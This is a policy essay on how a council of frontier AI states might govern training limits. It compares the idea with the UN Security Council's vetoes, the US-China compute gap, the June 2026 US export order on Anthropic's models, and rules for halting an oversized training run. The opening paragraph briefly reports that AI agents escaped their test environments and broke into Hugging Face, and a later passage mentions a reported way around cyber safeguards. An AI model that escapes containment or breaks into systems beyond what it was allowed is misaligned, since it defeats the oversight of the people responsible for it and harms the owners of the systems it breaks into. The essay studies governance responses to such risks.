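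The September 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the risk of losing control of it. France called it two months after AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The speakers included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

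The permanent members disagreed about what should follow. France wanted common rules and a global system of governance within the UN. China called for international cooperation that balanced safety with development. Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and international talks to proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

The Security Council already has the legal power to do much of what the two drafts propose. It could declare uncontrolled AI development a threat to the peace and order every UN member to limit it. It made similarly general rules in 2001, when it ordered all states to stop the financing of terrorism. Such an order would bind even countries that refused to join a new treaty. But any of the five permanent members could veto it, whereas the council that Scher and colleagues propose would start with two vetoes.

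The Security Council has not even set up a committee on AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* concludes that this would take more agreement among the permanent members than now exists. It recommends smaller steps, such as regular briefings and asking the Council's existing experts to monitor how combatants use AI. It predicts resistance even to some of these, because permanent members are developing the military systems the Council would be trying to regulate.

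## Would a council of frontier AI states last in the same way?

Someone who expects a council of frontier AI states to last as long as the Security Council has would reason roughly like this:

1. The permanent five have kept their position since 1945.
2. They kept it because of certain features of the arrangement.
3. A council of frontier AI states would share those features.
4. So it could last in the same way.

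The permanent five have kept their position, but we can't tell from one long-lived council which of its features mattered. Four conditions may have helped. The great powers of 1945 stayed powerful for decades, the Charter required little of ordinary members, governments commanded the armies that made them powerful, and the UN could survive when the Council failed to reach a decision. A new treaty could copy the Charter's seats and vetoes, but not these conditions.

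### How long a lead lasts

Britain and France kept their seats as their relative power declined, so a state can keep a privilege after losing the strength that earned it. An AI council would be less able to function with outdated membership. The Security Council can still function when India's economy outgrows France's, but a single frontier developer outside an AI council could defeat a training limit that everyone else obeys.

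Most public estimates of the gap compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models that companies keep on their own computers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score and finds when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, but the gap grows by a day each day until the developer releases a better model. Several leading open models since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

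Other measures give similar results. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability for models released since January 2026. The gap seems larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model in October, China's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. These two cybersecurity estimates come from different tests, so they do not show that the gap has since widened.

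The order at the top also changes quickly. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that in October one widely used index ranked Kimi above the best models from OpenAI and Google and behind only one Anthropic model. By December a newer Anthropic model had a clear lead.

These figures compare ways of releasing models, not countries, and American and Chinese companies may both have stronger unreleased models. Still, the figures suggest that China is months, not years, behind the United States, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb. Other countries, such as India and France, can download Kimi and use a model close to the frontier, but that does not enable them to train the next one.

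Training takes enormous numbers of chips, and here the gap is much wider. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. The American share of new capacity rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many are slower models.

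These shares could change faster than they appear to. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter doubles every nine months. If growth has been steady, about half of all existing capacity is less than nine months old. A country that could buy enough chips might therefore reach a large share within two or three years.

The main obstacle would be getting the chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that one to three companies control many steps in making AI chips. By contrast, each of the goods that nuclear exporters restrict has six to 59 manufacturers. But some chips get past the export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade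 data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. Belfield also warns that better algorithms, or ways of spreading training over many sites, would weaken any system based on controlling chips.

The supply chain therefore protects the American and Chinese lead better than the benchmark scores suggest, but neither country controls all of it, because it also runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmakers need. A council of the United States and China alone would depend on several governments that had no seat.

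### What outsiders would give up

The UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's binding decisions, which for most of them usually means applying sanctions to another country. They also pay a share of the budget and give up the right to attack their neighbours, which benefits them as long as their neighbours do the same, but no state had to close an industry to join.

How much outsiders would give up under a training ban depends on where the limit is set. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴, which would forbid runs larger than a twentieth of that size, so many countries would give up something their companies could already do. Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ is fifty times what GPT-4 used. Hardly any company outside the United States and China could afford such a run today, so most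 governments would lose nothing at first.

The burden would grow, though, because a fixed limit would apply to more companies and universities every year as chips get cheaper. The council could keep raising the limit, but that would restrain the leading developers less. The Charter's demands on ordinary members have not grown in this way.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a closer comparison, because it does require most countries to give up a powerful technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for AI. According to one of them, the treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. The United States and China do not yet agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like, or on whether restraint would benefit them both.

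Treaties of this kind also offer ordinary members something in return. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy and that the chemical weapons agency supports peaceful chemistry. An AI council could offer access to the leading models, as Forethought proposes. A government that took the risk of extinction seriously might accept a ban without any such benefit, but others would mostly see two rich competitors protecting their lead and would want to know how reliable the promised access was.

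### Exclusion without a treaty

In 1945 each permanent member's power rested largely on an army that took orders from its government, whereas private companies develop frontier AI. A government can promise other countries only what it can make its companies do, and Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A country's standing among frontier AI states also depends on how its companies perform. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and that its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

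The US government nevertheless showed in June 2026 that it could quickly control access to a model. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

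The government was worried about a reported way around the safeguards that keep the models from helping with cyberattacks, but it did not publish the letter or explain its reasons. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never sent one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department was also now treating remote use as an export, though it had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.

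On 26 June the government let more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company promised to let the government test future models before release (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

The practical damage abroad was small. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI's comparable model remained available, as did open models a few months behind. The political reaction was much stronger. Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". The French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared it to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo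 on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that treating allies as adversaries encourages them to respond in kind.

The order excluded citizens of all eight countries that Forethought would invite to found its project with the United States, and their governments had no vote and no appeal. Even a junior place in a treaty that guaranteed notice and continued access would be an improvement for them. The United States, however, can already deny its models to foreigners without giving anyone a vote, so it would need some other reason to sign. The obvious one is that a letter to Anthropic cannot stop a company in China from training models.

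The episode also makes private ownership look like less of an obstacle to a treaty. A government that can make a company withdraw its main product within hours can probably make it stop a training run, though an American court might rule that Congress never gave the Commerce Department that power. It is much less certain that a government would want to stop one of its own companies because a foreign council asked.

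### A training run over the limit

When a permanent member vetoes a Security Council resolution, the situation stays as it was. In Syria, the war continued for years, but most other governments could tolerate the deadlock, and the Council went on to other business. A council that exists to limit AI would have little other business. If it could not stop a prohibited training run, the members that obeyed the limit would fall further behind each month while a competitor ignored it.

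Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁶ FLOP. An American company begins a run of twice that size, which will take a hundred days at a steady rate, and passes the limit on day 50. On day 60 China works out from the data centre's size and electricity use that the run has passed the limit, and asks the council to order a halt. Each further day of training adds computation equal to 2 per cent of the limit. After forty days without a decision, the company has a finished model. The countries' roles could equally be reversed.

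Under a Charter-style rule, with fifteen members and five vetoes, the United States could defeat the halt even if the other fourteen members voted for it. The Charter's duty to abstain would not help, because it does not cover enforcement and members have let it lapse. The company would still be breaking the treaty, and the vote would show how isolated the United States was. The Netherlands or Japan might then withhold equipment. If the company were Brazilian, the halt would pass unless one of the five vetoed it to protect the company.

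If the council consists of the United States and China and must be unanimous, the American refusal also prevents a decision, but no majority publicly opposes it. Nuclear arms control has worked this way. Wasil and colleagues describe the commissions that oversaw the START treaties, in which American and Russian officials had to agree on everything. The officials resolved their disputes under the original treaty. Under its successor, New START, Russia refused to resume inspections after the pandemic, the United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation a month later. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check that the other was doing so.

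A two-member system depends on what each side can do if the other cheats. A government that discovers its rival has extra missiles can restore the balance by building more of its own. But if the danger comes from the AI itself, China would add to it by responding to an oversized training run with one of its own.

One possible remedy is to bar the accused state from voting. In a council of two, this would let China stop any American training run just by alleging a breach, and neither government would sign such a treaty. The rule is more reasonable in a council of fifteen, where a halt would need nine of the remaining fourteen votes, but Britain or France could still veto it on behalf of the United States, as they did over Panama in 1989. The treaty would also have to define which state counts as the accused, since an American company might be training its model in Norway.

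| Rule | Likely vote on the halt | Result | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter-style veto | 14 for, 1 against | No halt | Others may withhold chips or equipment |
| Unanimity between two states | 1 for, 1 against | No halt | China withdraws or exceeds the limit too |
| Accused state barred, two members | 1 for | Halt ordered | The United States ignores it or leaves |
| Accused state barred, fifteen members | Up to 14 for | Halt ordered unless an ally vetoes it | The United States obeys, ignores it or leaves |

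The council could reach a decision by barring the accused state from voting, but the United States would still have to enforce that decision against its own company. It would probably demand protection from such votes before joining, as the great powers did in 1945.

A better rule might copy the one that restored UN sanctions on Iran. A halt would begin automatically once technical inspectors reported a breach, and would last until the council voted to lift it. A veto could then prolong the halt but not prevent it. If the inspectors were wrong, China could use its veto to keep a lawful American training run idle for months. Russia and China also responded to the return of the Iran sanctions by obstructing the people who supervise them, and a government that rejected a halt could do the same to inspectors. Still, an automatic halt would at least make the government that wanted training to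 continue responsible for finding the votes.

A government might hesitate to protect a dangerous training run if it believed that the result could kill its own people too. Russia had no comparable reason to hold back its vetoes over Syria. But leaders would have to believe that the danger was real and that this particular run posed it, while a company that had already spent billions of dollars told them it was safe.

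### Whether to name the members

A treaty that names its privileged members can start work at once, while one that awards seats by a criterion invites arguments about the test, such as the one that occupied India and the ILO for nearly three years. A small council can also change its rules quickly, which is more valuable in AI than in most fields. If growth continues at its present rate, the world will be adding computing capacity more than six times as fast at the end of a two-year ratification process as at the start. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. If they are right, a coalition that waited for a universal treaty would act too late.

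Fewer members also make compliance easier to check. Belfield expects international rules to concern only five to ten of the world's largest companies. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres, the inspections would cover about 82 per cent of the computing power installed since 2022. The remaining 18 per cent is nearly twice China's share, so the two countries could not ignore it, but it is spread over many countries.

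Secrecy is a more doubtful advantage. Inspectors who examine a training run may learn how to repeat it, and the United States once rejected a way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it feared exposing companies' secrets. A council of two would let fewer people see the details, but they would include the other side's officials, from whom each government most wants to keep them. Hatz also cites research on how Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the wartime atomic bomb project despite its tight security, and an argument that secrecy harmed the trust governments needed for later cooperation.

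The most familiar objection to a named list is that excluded countries resent it. Resentment has not dislodged the permanent five, so it probably would not end an AI council on its own. It is more dangerous when the excluded countries can act on it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control nuclear materials. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead, rejected it and built its own bomb. Few countries could build a frontier model alone today, but some could withhold equipment from the council's members or host companies that wanted to avoid the limit. AI Frontiers urges European governments to coordinate with Britain, India, South Korea, Japan and Canada so that no single government can dictate who gets access.

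Another objection is that members would exempt themselves. They could do so openly with a veto, as in the training-run example, or by writing exceptions into the rules. When the American government relaxed its order on Mythos in June, the first organisations to regain access were American ones that it had chosen. A council of two might similarly agree that its own military research did not count towards the training limit, and no other member could outvote it.

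The membership could also become outdated within a few years. A state whose companies had fallen behind would keep its veto and lose little by blocking a decision, so it could demand concessions in return for its consent. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than forty states that coordinates export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, has had a similar problem. It decides by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists. A hostile member can do the most damage by blocking updates when technology is changing, because that is when the lists matter most.

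Which of these arguments is stronger probably depends on how long the limit has to last. For an emergency agreement of two or three years, a named list is hard to improve on, because the American and Chinese lead in chips should hold and few other governments would have time to organise against it. Scher and colleagues want their limit to last for decades if necessary. In that time, a third country's developers are likely to reach the frontier. Both founders would have to agree to seat that country on the proposed Executive Council, and each would have reason to refuse an ally of the other.
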